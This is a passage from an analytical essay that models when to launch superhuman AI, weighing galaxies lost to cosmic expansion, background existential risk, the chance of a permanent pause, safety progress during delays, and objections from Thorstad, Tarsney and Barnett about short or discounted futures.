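Both sides therefore favour gathering matter early, and neither gives a reason to think that a year's delay loses much more than 1 part in 5 billion. Their dispute does affect the scale claim, because the estimated number of possible digital lives changes by a factor of 10³⁰ depending on which side is right. Ord warns that this factor is an upper bound, because hardware may not work reliably at such low temperatures.

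### If dark energy is not constant

Ord's radius of 16.5 billion light years depends on dark energy behaving in future as it has in the past. Cosmologists describe its behaviour by a number, w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The standard model sets w at exactly −1. Ord sorts the alternatives by what they would do to the reach of a civilisation:

- If w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are ever reachable. The results are roughly the same.
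- If w stays above −1/3, acceleration ends and there is no limit to the number of galaxies that a traveller could reach, given enough time.
- If w stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", and a civilisation has a deadline.

The best evidence that dark energy is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. In March 2025, its team presented an analysis of the first three years of data, which suggests that the acceleration of the universe's expansion is weakening. According to *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026), combining those data with supernovae and the radiation left over from the Big Bang favours changing dark energy at about 3 to 4 sigma. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy of 3 sigma or more about once in 370 tries. Physicists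 usually require 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

The strength of the signal for changing dark energy depends on the supernova data and on how researchers model the change. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five models with three sets of supernovae and found signals between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. One model comparison cited in the E-value paper slightly favours constant dark energy. However, *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that repeated checks have not traced the signal to any single dataset. Lea (2026) reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also points to changing dark energy.

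Experts still disagree about whether dark energy is changing. In Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans calls herself "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou replies that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) adds that measurements of the expansion alone could never distinguish changing dark energy from gravity that works differently than Einstein described.

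Even a firm result from DESI would leave the size of the affectable universe uncertain, because DESI measures past expansion and the affectable universe depends on expansion over tens of billions of years to come. If dark energy keeps weakening, more galaxies would probably stay within reach for longer, so each year of delay would lose less. Ord cautions that unlimited travel might not bring unlimited resources, since most matter may decay before anyone reaches it.

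The exception would be a collapse, in which dark energy fades so far that gravity pulls the universe back together in a "Big Crunch". Schilling describes this as a remote possibility. If it happened in 20 billion years, and the settled region grew with the cube of time until then, a year's delay would lose four times 1 part in 20 billion, which is again 1 part in 5 billion. A Big Rip would set a similar deadline, but the models that Wang and colleagues fitted don't suggest one, because they put w below −1 in the past and above it today.

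### The estimates side by side

The table's worst figure for delay is 5 million years per percentage point of existential risk. At that rate, a fifty-year delay is as bad as adding 0.00001 percentage points of risk. The rows on starlight, rival civilisations and collapse use the made-up cases above.

| Assumption | Annual loss rate (δ) | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant dark energy, ships near light speed (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
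| The same, with ships at 10% of light speed | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Rough ceiling from the universe's age (Christiano) | at most 1 in 10 billion | at least 100 million years |
| Expansion plus wasted starlight | 1 in 3.3 billion | 33 million years |
| Earth only, habitable for a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Earth only, habitable for 500 million years | 1 in 500 million | 5 million years |
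| Rivals on every side, a billion light years away at the border | 1 in 670 million | 6.7 million years |
| Others replace 84% of what humanity would achieve, but nothing lost through delay | 1 in 800 million of what human survival adds | 8 million years |
| Civilisation gathers matter early and computes later | about 1 in 5 billion | about 50 million years |
| Dark energy fades and removes the limit on travel | below 1 in 5 billion | more than 50 million years |
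| Universe collapses in 20 billion years | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |

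## How long to wait when other dangers continue

On the impersonal view, lost galaxies are a tiny part of the expected loss from delay. The larger part comes from the chance that something else will destroy humanity in the meantime. Even asteroids matter more than the expansion of the universe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites Ord's estimate that an asteroid has about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. That is 1 in 100 million a year, or 50 times the share of galaxies that Ord estimates is lost each year, 1 in 5 billion. Ord considers engineered diseases far more dangerous than asteroids.

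A superhuman AI that did what people wanted could remove many of the other dangers, so the best launch date depends on how large those dangers are and how fast the risk from AI falls.

### A rule for choosing the date

Let h be the background risk, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superhuman AI while people delay its launch. Let p(t) be the launch risk after t years, the chance that superhuman AI causes an existential catastrophe if people launch it then. Assume for now that a successful launch ends the background risk. The expected value of launching after t years is then proportional to

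e^(−(δ + h)t) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the share of the future that remains after the wait. It shrinks at a rate of δ + h a year, because some galaxies move out of reach and humanity may not survive long enough to launch anything. The second factor is the chance that the launch goes well.

Waiting pays for as long as the second factor grows faster, in proportion, than the first one shrinks:

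−p′(t) ÷ (1 − p(t)) > δ + h

Here −p′(t) is the rate at which launch risk is falling. Suppose launch risk is 20% and another year of safety work would lower it to 18%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%, so waiting is worthwhile if the background risk during that year is below about 2.5%.

The rule divides by 1 − p(t) because a background catastrophe does less damage when the launch would probably have failed anyway. If launch risk is 50%, AI would later have cut off half of the futures that a nuclear war cuts off.

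For a full example, suppose launch risk starts at 20% and falls by roughly a tenth of its current level each year, so that p(t) = 0.2e^(−0.1t). Its rate of fall is then 0.1 × p(t), and waiting stops paying when

p(t) = (δ + h) ÷ (0.1 + δ + h)

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only lost galaxies | 184 years | 0.0000002% | almost 100% |
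| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2.5% or more | none | 20% | 80% or less if people wait |

Someone who considered only the galaxies lost by waiting would wait until the risk from AI had almost vanished. Adding a risk of one in a thousand per year from other dangers cuts the wait by five-sixths.

The table makes the exact date look more important than it is. With a background risk of 0.1%, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if people launch at once, 91.7% after 10 years, 95.4% after 20, 96.1% after 30 and 95.7% after 40. Most of the gain comes in the first decade, and launching ten years after the 30-year mark does less harm than launching ten years before it.

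The best wait also depends on how fast safety improves. With the same background risk, changing the number in the exponent from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the best wait to 79 years, and changing it to 0.5 shortens the wait to 9. If the number is below 0.004, it is best to launch at once, because safety improves too slowly to make up for the danger of waiting. Although he counts only people alive now, Bostrom finds a similar pattern in his 2026 paper on timing, with the longest waits when safety progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to be useful.

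### How much launch risk to accept

Binder published a simpler version of this model in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder weighs the one-off "transition" risk of launching superintelligence against "state" risk, which accumulates while humanity stays vulnerable. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. This is the rule above with δ set to zero. Because δ is so small, the two versions give almost the same dates for any realistic background risk.

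"Safety improvement" here means growth in the chance of success. Readers can easily confuse this with the proportional fall in the chance of failure, which gives a very different answer. In the worked example, launch risk falls each year by about 10% of its current level, but the chance of success grows by only 2.5% in the first year and by less each year after that. A reader who compared the 10% with a background risk of 1% would wrongly conclude that waiting is always better.

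The model can also give an acceptable level of risk instead of a date. If background risk is a constant h and launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate r, the highest launch risk worth accepting is h ÷ (h + r). With r at 10% a year, that is about 1% when background risk is 0.1% a year, and 9% when it is 1% a year. If launch risk starts higher, it takes longer to fall to the acceptable level, but the level stays the same.

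This explains why a government might want to launch sooner than is good for humanity. Suppose leaders put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% for their own state, while it is 0.1% for humanity as a whole. If they care mainly about their own state, they will accept a 9% risk from AI, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

The model also implies that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous AI remains. Even a very small constant yearly risk adds up to near-certain catastrophe over a long enough time, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. That conclusion fails if people can find another way to reduce background risk towards zero.

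### Estimates of background risk

The estimates that McAleese uses come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. All are chances of an existential catastrophe.

| Source of danger | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
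| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |

McAleese treats the first five rows as state risks and adds them up to about 0.003% a year. He guesses that superhuman AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. He concludes that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could put off superhuman AI for a thousand years without much harm. By his own figures, though, there would be no reason to wait more than 50 years. Launch risk would reach zero by then, and the other 950 years would add about three percentage points of state risk.

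McAleese calls the dangers in the last three rows step risks, because each comes from the arrival of a risky technology. Together they add up to a risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% estimate for AI. Spread evenly over the century, they bring the total background risk to about 0.09% a year. The best wait in the worked example is then 31 years, compared with 65 years when only state risks are counted.

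He suggests speeding up AI if each year without it adds more than about 1% to existential risk. This threshold is too low for most of the wait. When launch risk is 50%, reducing it by one percentage point raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. The threshold should therefore start at about 2% a year and fall towards 1% as launch risk approaches zero. None of the background estimates above comes close to either number.

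The estimates that matter most have the weakest support. Craters and fossils give some idea of how often asteroids and volcanoes cause mass extinctions, but nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics. About three-fifths of the 8% comes from the rows for "unforeseen" and "other" human-made dangers. Those numbers are one philosopher's judgement, and McAleese adopts them without making separate estimates. McAleese admits that both the total and how it will change over the century are uncertain.

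Background risk could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than 0.1% a year. In the worked example, the best wait is 53 years if the risk is 0.01% and 8 years if it is 1%. Someone who considered these equally likely should plan to wait about 15 years, which is closer to the shorter wait because most of the expected loss from background risk comes from the 1% case. But each decade that passed without a catastrophe would be some evidence for the lower figure, and so a reason to wait longer.

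AI itself could also raise background risk. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the time superhuman AI becomes possible, they will probably rise. Weaker AI systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones, or give rival states so much to gain or lose that they go to war. People who paused at that point would have to live with those systems throughout the pause.

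A war could make AI more dangerous even if humanity could recover from the war itself. McAleese points out that a conflict between great powers would make it harder for governments to cooperate on AI and might encourage them to develop it recklessly. A delay that left more time for such a war could raise launch risk while barely changing the estimate of h.

### Dangers that arrive with a new technology

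A constant yearly risk is a reasonable model for nuclear war. It is a poor model for a danger that comes all at once, when someone invents a particular technology. In that case, what matters is whether superhuman AI arrives before or after the invention.

Suppose launch risk falls as in the worked example, and the only other danger is a new technology due in 12 years. Launching AI just before the technology arrives gives a 94% chance of a good outcome. If the technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, facing it without AI and then waiting until AI is almost perfectly safe is slightly better, at 95%. If the chance of catastrophe is 7%, waiting gives only 93%, so launching first is better. Lowering a guess about the risk of an uninvented technology from 7% to 5% therefore moves the best launch date from 12 years away to more than a century away.

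McAleese prefers to slow down other dangerous technologies as well as AI. He draws on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. If biosafety research advances while dangerous biotechnology and AI are both delayed, humanity gains time for alignment with less added danger. McAleese accepts that this would take a lot of coordination. Without that coordination, he thinks delaying AI by another year could still be worthwhile, but delaying it by hundreds of years would not be.

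### If the pause never ends

The model assumes that people who wait will eventually launch, but they may never do so. If humanity never built superhuman AI and therefore never left Earth, it would lose nearly all the value that the impersonal view places on the future. A 1% chance of permanent stagnation would be about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction or, on Ord's figures, a delay of 50 million years.

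If q is the chance that a pause never ends, and s is the share of the future's value that humanity could still achieve without superhuman AI, the expected loss from a permanent pause is q × (1 − s) of that value. Someone who thinks people have an even chance of settling other galaxies by slower means should put s at about a half. For them, a 1% chance of a permanent pause is as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction. The loss is smaller still because the launch that a permanent pause prevents might have gone wrong.

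The table shows how high q can be before a pause does more harm than launching at once. These limits hold if permanent stagnation has no value, launch risk falls as in the worked example, and people otherwise pause for the best length of time.

| Launch risk today | Highest acceptable q, background risk 0.1% a year | Highest acceptable q, background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | no pause is worthwhile |
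| 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 35% |

For someone who thinks AI is already fairly safe, even a modest chance that a pause would become permanent is a strong reason not to pause. Someone who expects a 50% chance of catastrophe from AI could support a pause even if it had a one in three chance of lasting forever.

Bostrom lists a "permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that governments presented as brief could become a lasting ban, or they could keep extending it without ever making it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Repeated delay could also happen without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades, each new group of leaders may have good reasons to delay.

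Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad control over timing. If one company pauses while it is ahead, the pause ends when its rivals catch up. A strictly enforced global ban has no such limit, because nobody could continue the work. The enforcement that stops reckless developers therefore also makes it easier for a pause to last forever.

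The forum post *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* expresses more concern. Its author sees a considerable chance that if society pauses AI at all, it will in practice impose an indefinite ban. If "considerable" means 20%, that chance is already too high for someone in the middle row of the table.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on 30 November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, gives a different argument that a pause could become permanent. It argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. According to wolajacy, AI progress depends on steadily improving computer chips and a huge rise in investment. Investment relies on momentum and investors are easily frightened away, so wolajacy expects that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period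 in which money and interest dry up.

An AI winter would be a much smaller loss than a permanent ban. If chips kept improving, building superhuman AI would keep getting cheaper, so somebody could restart the work. A 100-year winter would lose only 1 part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe during those years would be about 10%, which is serious but far from losing everything. Anyone who claims that a winter would be as bad as a permanent ban has to explain why investors and governments would stay away for good.

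Three weeks earlier, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had rejected the worry that a stop would be permanent. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace compares refusing to stop dangerous AI for this reason to being on fire and refusing help in case you can never get warm again. Grace also finds it odd to assume that people today are so much more capable of acting than future people.

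To test this in the model, suppose that once AI is safe enough, there is a constant chance each year that people end the pause. If that chance is 2% and the yearly background risk is 0.1%, they have a 95% chance of restarting before a catastrophe (2 ÷ 2.1). If both are 0.1%, the chance falls to 50%. Grace's argument works if later generations keep getting real opportunities to restart. Bostrom's swimmer is a reason to doubt that they would take those opportunities, and a powerful enforcement body could remove them.

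Another forum post, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, argues that pausing can be the best choice even if AI carries only a 5% risk of ruin. It says critics should judge the best pause that supporters could realistically get, not one designed without any attempt to limit side effects. At a 5% risk, the chance that the pause becomes permanent can be at most 2.5% according to the table, so an agreement would need a credible way to end the pause.

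### Whether waiting makes the launch safer

Every positive waiting time above depends on launch risk falling during the delay. If launch risk stays the same, waiting only adds background risk, and if it rises, waiting is even worse. AI becomes safer during the delay only if researchers make progress, and they may not be able to make much before more capable systems exist.

Bostrom expects safety research to make only moderate progress until developers have a system nearly ready to launch. They could then study that system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up safety research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In his model, progress is fastest for weeks or months and stays fairly rapid for about another year. Eventually it becomes very slow as researchers run out of easier problems.

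If he is right, a late pause is worth much more than an early one. Suppose launch risk is 20%, early work cuts it by 3% of its current level each year, and work on a nearly finished system halves it each year for two years. Ten early years alone reduce the risk to 14.7%, while two late years alone reduce it to 5%. Doing both reduces it to 3.7%, but adding the early decade is worthwhile only if background risk is below about 0.14% a year. Ord's estimates are just under that limit, so the early pause would help slightly if they are right and do harm if the true risk is twice as high.

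A nearly finished system would also give developers something to test. Suppose the system is equally likely to have a 2% or a 38% launch risk, an average of 20%. With a background risk of 1% a year, choosing a launch date without testing gives at best an 84% chance of a good outcome. A perfect and immediate test would let developers launch now if the risk is 2% and spend 14 years improving the system if it is 38%, which raises the overall chance to 88%. Real tests are much less reliable. In his model, Bostrom assumes that tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Testing also helps only if decision-makers are willing to delay when the results are bad.

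In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) supports the late pause as a fallback. His first choice is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the most careful companies to get ahead, stop together just before superintelligence, and spend their whole lead on alignment research, using systems that are almost superintelligent. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

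Geoffrey Irving is less confident that near-superhuman systems will settle the matter. In the interview that Reed summarises, he argues that experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence from below, so theoretical work matters too. He also thinks that alignment researchers inside AI companies face diminishing returns. If the missing work is theoretical, people can do it now, and an early pause gives them more time before anyone builds the dangerous system. Carlsmith adds that the length of a pause still matters if AIs do most of the alignment research, because they need time too.

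A pause may not apply to everyone. Suppose a careful developer could launch today with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and launch with an 8% risk. A less careful rival would launch with a 30% risk. Waiting makes catastrophe more likely if it gives the rival more than about a 9% chance of launching first. The threshold is this low because a year of safety work reduces the careful developer's risk by only 2 percentage points, while the rival's launch would be 22 points riskier than the careful developer's delayed one.

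Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, opposes unilateral pauses. He argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and take greater risks. Bostrom notes that it is currently unclear who leads, and that any lead is a few months.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company's pause need not be unconditional. The company could move its staff to alignment research and product work, then resume training if its rivals didn't pause too. That limits how far rivals can get ahead, but it still uses up some of the lead. A company with a six-month lead that waited three months to see whether others would follow would have only three months left for Alexander's pause at the brink. Irving thinks the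 attempt is worthwhile, partly because he doubts that companies would act on a promise to pause only if others do, since they would have to judge ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions. He also told Reed that fewer than ten company bosses and political leaders might be enough to slow frontier development substantially.

An international agreement could stop more rivals, but it might weaken with time. Carlsmith explains that governments can monitor large collections of computer chips more easily than research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, a secret project can do more with the chips it has hidden. Progress in chips and algorithms could also build up unused capability, which researchers call an overhang, and lead to a sudden jump when the pause ends. Society would then have no chance to get used to the intermediate systems.

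In the model, secret projects are another danger of waiting. If the worked example with a background risk of 0.1% also includes a 2% chance each year that someone breaks the agreement and launches a system with a 50% risk, the best wait falls from 30 years to 8. Better inspections would lengthen it again, so spending on enforcement can give safety research more time.

Carlsmith still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back AI considerably as it became more powerful. He especially emphasises "building the brakes", meaning giving governments and companies the ability to stop if they get stronger evidence that they need to.

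## What changes if the future is short or discounted

The rule for choosing a launch date assumed that a successful launch ends the other dangers. If it doesn't, humanity could survive superhuman AI and still die out a few centuries later in a war or an engineered pandemic. The future that safety work protects would then be far shorter than Bostrom supposed, and each year would be a larger share of it.

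Let r be the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, the same before and after launch. Humanity then lasts about 1/r years on average. Suppose each year after launch is worth v, and each year before launch is worth very little by comparison.

- The whole future has an expected value of v ÷ r.
- A year's delay loses about v, which is a fraction r of that future.
- Cutting launch risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × v ÷ r.

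The gain offsets a delay of about 0.01 ÷ r years. The table leaves out the galaxies lost to cosmic expansion.

| Yearly risk that never goes away (r) | Expected future | Delay worth one percentage point of launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 billion (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 5 billion years | 50 million years |
| 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
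| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year |

The first row matches Ord's estimate, because losing 1 in 5 billion of the galaxies each year is as bad as a 1 in 5 billion chance of losing everything.

In the last two rows, speed matters even for delays that people propose. To be justified, a ten-year delay has to cut launch risk by about one percentage point if r is 0.1%, and by nearly ten if r is 1%. It might do so, since ten years of waiting cut launch risk from 20% to about 7% in the earlier worked example. But whether to wait then depends on how fast safety improves, and the size of the universe has no bearing on that.

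Faster growth after launch wouldn't change the table. A civilisation that expands for as long as it survives has a more valuable future, but delaying launch by a year still loses a fraction r of that value.

### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the higher people think existential risk is, the harder it is for them to claim that reducing it has astronomical value. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and carries the same risk. The future is then worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

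In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human existence, however high the risk was, because humanity still faces the same risk in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 years if it is 2%.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to lower biological risk by a hundredth of its current level. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake. With a 2% chance of a biological catastrophe per century, their method gives

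10¹⁶ × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 trillion years of life saved, at about 13 cents each.

Thorstad sets the risk from all causes at 20% per century and assumes that the money lowers biological risk only in this century. If civilisation survives this century's biological danger, it would then last about five more centuries on average, instead of 10,000. The cost per year of life rises 2,000-fold to $250, compared with his estimate of about $100 for the best global health programmes.

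Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's later claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplies the cut by the 10¹⁶ lives that Earth could support over the next billion years. Thorstad replies that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in every century must stay below about two in a million. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

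That reply is strong if the risk stays high. But if later centuries would be very safe, a small cut in this century's risk raises the chance of reaching the distant future by nearly the same amount, and Bostrom's multiplication is roughly right.

Thorstad's third complaint is about population. He cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman. MacAskill's comparable figure is 50 quadrillion, which assumes a steady population of ten billion for 500 million years. Thorstad accepts that digital minds might multiply in a way that humans do not. That is a serious possibility in any future with superhuman AI.

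### A brief time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is the time-of-perils hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, existential risk is high now because humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, but it will fall to a low level if we survive the next few centuries.

Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing risk enormously valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably die out before the risk falls.

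Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how that would happen or how far it would lower the risk. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger will pass, but objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the most feared risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety.

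Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, and natural causes make up only a tiny part of that. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth. People farther away might have years of warning, but settling many star systems would take millennia.

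In a footnote, he sets aside the version of the hypothesis that matters most for superhuman AI, in which AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every existential risk. He says the question is too difficult to address in the space of a paper.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* takes up that idea, arguing that a benign superintelligence might neutralise the other risks permanently. It suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which the author calls a subjective judgement. Even a 5% chance of a billion-year future adds 50 million years to humanity's expected lifespan. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that risk ever falls to nearly zero.

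This reply supports the scale claim more than the ratio claim. The table shows three ways a yearly risk that starts at 0.1% could develop.

| What happens to the 0.1% yearly risk | Expected future | Delay worth one percentage point of launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| It never falls | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| Aligned AI cuts it to 1 in a billion | about 1 billion years | 10 years |
| It falls to 1 in a billion a century from now, whenever AI arrives | about 900 million years | about 10 million years |

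If aligned AI ends the danger, the future is a million times longer than if the danger never ends, but the break-even delay is still ten years. Humanity must survive each extra year without AI's protection, so a year's delay puts 0.1% of that long future at risk. The break-even delay returns to millions of years only if the danger ends on a schedule that AI doesn't affect. Anyone who expects aligned AI to end the time of perils has a strong reason to make it safe, but also a reason not to wait for very small improvements.

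### Effects that later events wipe out

Our actions might also make no lasting difference to a very long future, a worry Tarsney calls the epistemic challenge to longtermism. The far future is large, but the further ahead we look, the less well we can predict how we will affect it. Tarsney asks how quickly our ability to predict would have to decline before helping people in the near future did more good than trying to improve the far future.

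Tarsney's model compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. For a deliberately low estimate, Tarsney supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for those thousand years, they would raise the chance by one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million would raise it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

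Later events can cancel this effect. A second catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have replaced it, so that saving humanity made no difference from then on. Tarsney combines both possibilities into a single yearly rate, r. The chance that the effect still matters after t years is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the spending is

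2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × ∫ (value of civilisation in year t) × e^(−rt) dt

How low r has to be depends heavily on whether people leave Earth. If they spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light and 300 million people live around each star, reducing existential risk beats public health when r is below about 0.0135% a year. If they stay on Earth, r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million. Thorstad thinks settlers would spend about a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, which makes the threshold for a spacefaring civilisation almost ten times lower.

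The guess about what $1 million can achieve matters just as much. If that sum cut existential risk by one in ten billion, and a future civilisation in our solar system were worth a hundred times as much as today's, the threshold without settlement of other stars would rise to 0.6% a year. Tarsney also allows for uncertainty, and finds that a one in a thousand chance of settling the stars, combined with a one in a thousand chance that r is then no more than one in a million, makes spending on existential risk about 47 times as good as spending on public health. He is uneasy about resting the case on such small probabilities.

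Tarsney's comparison tests only the claim about scale, because he leaves out efforts to speed up progress. Even at his strict threshold for an Earthbound civilisation, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 800,000 years. The effects of safety work could therefore be too short-lived for it to beat a health programme but still last long enough for it to beat speeding up progress.

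Replacement by another species or an alien civilisation would weaken the ratio claim. If another species replaced us a million years after our extinction and did equally well, extinction would lose a million years of civilisation. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then be worth 10,000 years of delay. Tarsney thinks replacements would arrive at most about once every million years.

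### Discounting future welfare

A constant discount rate has the same effect on these sums as a constant risk of extinction. If welfare counts for 1% less with each year that passes, each year's delay loses 1% of the future's value. Writing ρ for the discount rate, one percentage point of launch risk is worth a delay of about

0.01 ÷ (δ + r + ρ) years.

If there are no other losses, that is five years at a discount rate of 0.2%, one year at 1%, and four months at 3%. At any rate economists ordinarily use, the loss of galaxies is irrelevant.

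Economists often discount future benefits for reasons that don't apply to welfare. An extra dollar does less for someone who is already rich, so if our descendants will be richer, a dollar for them matters less, but that gives us no reason to care less about their pain. Economists also discount because future benefits may never arrive. Only pure time preference makes a benefit less important simply because it comes later.

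Thorstad reports that many philosophers find pure time preference hard to justify, since the date of an injury doesn't seem to affect how bad it is. A constant discount rate also has extreme consequences over long periods. At 1% a year, someone living 5,000 years ago should have valued the lives of all eight billion people alive today less than a hundredth of a second of one life in their own time.

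The most promising defence of pure time preference appeals to partiality. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise favour itself and its immediate descendants. Thorstad cites Harry Lloyd and Andreas Mogensen, who have recently explored pure time preference or something close to it as a way of resisting longtermism.

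Partiality doesn't obviously support a constant rate, though. A person may care much more about a grandchild than about a descendant born in a thousand years, but hardly distinguish between descendants born in 10,000 and 11,000 years. If concern levelled off at a thousandth of its present strength, a billion-year future would still count for at least a million years. One percentage point of it would be worth at least 10,000 years, while a ten-year delay would lose at most ten.

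Another argument for discounting is that without it, people alive now might have to sacrifice almost everything for the enormous number of people who could live later. Someone who finds that demand unreasonable can instead reject the duty to do as much good as possible, and still accept that future suffering is as bad as present suffering.

Uncertainty about whether future people will exist is a better reason to discount. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, discounted for an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If that rate never changed, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The post calls this far too pessimistic, partly because nobody knows the true rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

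When it is unclear which of two rates is right, the lower one has more effect on the expected length of the future. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years, and one percentage point of risk reduction is worth about 56 years of delay, compared with ten at 0.1% alone. Someone who already includes extinction in r should leave it out of the discount rate to avoid counting it twice.

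### A pragmatic rate

Matthew Barnett doubts that many people would really accept a ten-million-year pause to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He suggests that even someone who cares only about the long-term future should use a pragmatic non-zero discount rate, because we know less about each future period than about the one before it. He thinks it is much harder to predict the world a billion years from now than a thousand years from now.

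Some people expect values and institutions to become fixed at some point, making the future predictable for billions of years. Barnett finds this highly speculative, but he accepts that there is a decent case against a constant discount rate and proposes tying the rate to how much change we expect. The rate could rise until AI reaches human level, then fall as technological progress slows.

The justified delay can be much longer if the rate later falls. At a constant 2% a year, reducing launch risk by one percentage point justifies up to six months of delay. If the rate is 2% for the next fifty years and 0.01% after that, the same reduction justifies about 65 years. But if the high rate lasts until superhuman AI arrives, delay prolongs it, and the limit is again six months.

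Ignorance about the future is a good reason to discount effects that may fade or reverse, such as the benefits of a new law, but a weaker reason to discount survival, because extinction is permanent. Tarsney similarly suggests that the effects of preventing extinction probably last longer than those of reforming institutions. Barnett's case would be stronger if we were also unsure whether a future with people would be better than one without them.

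### Which objections change the ratio

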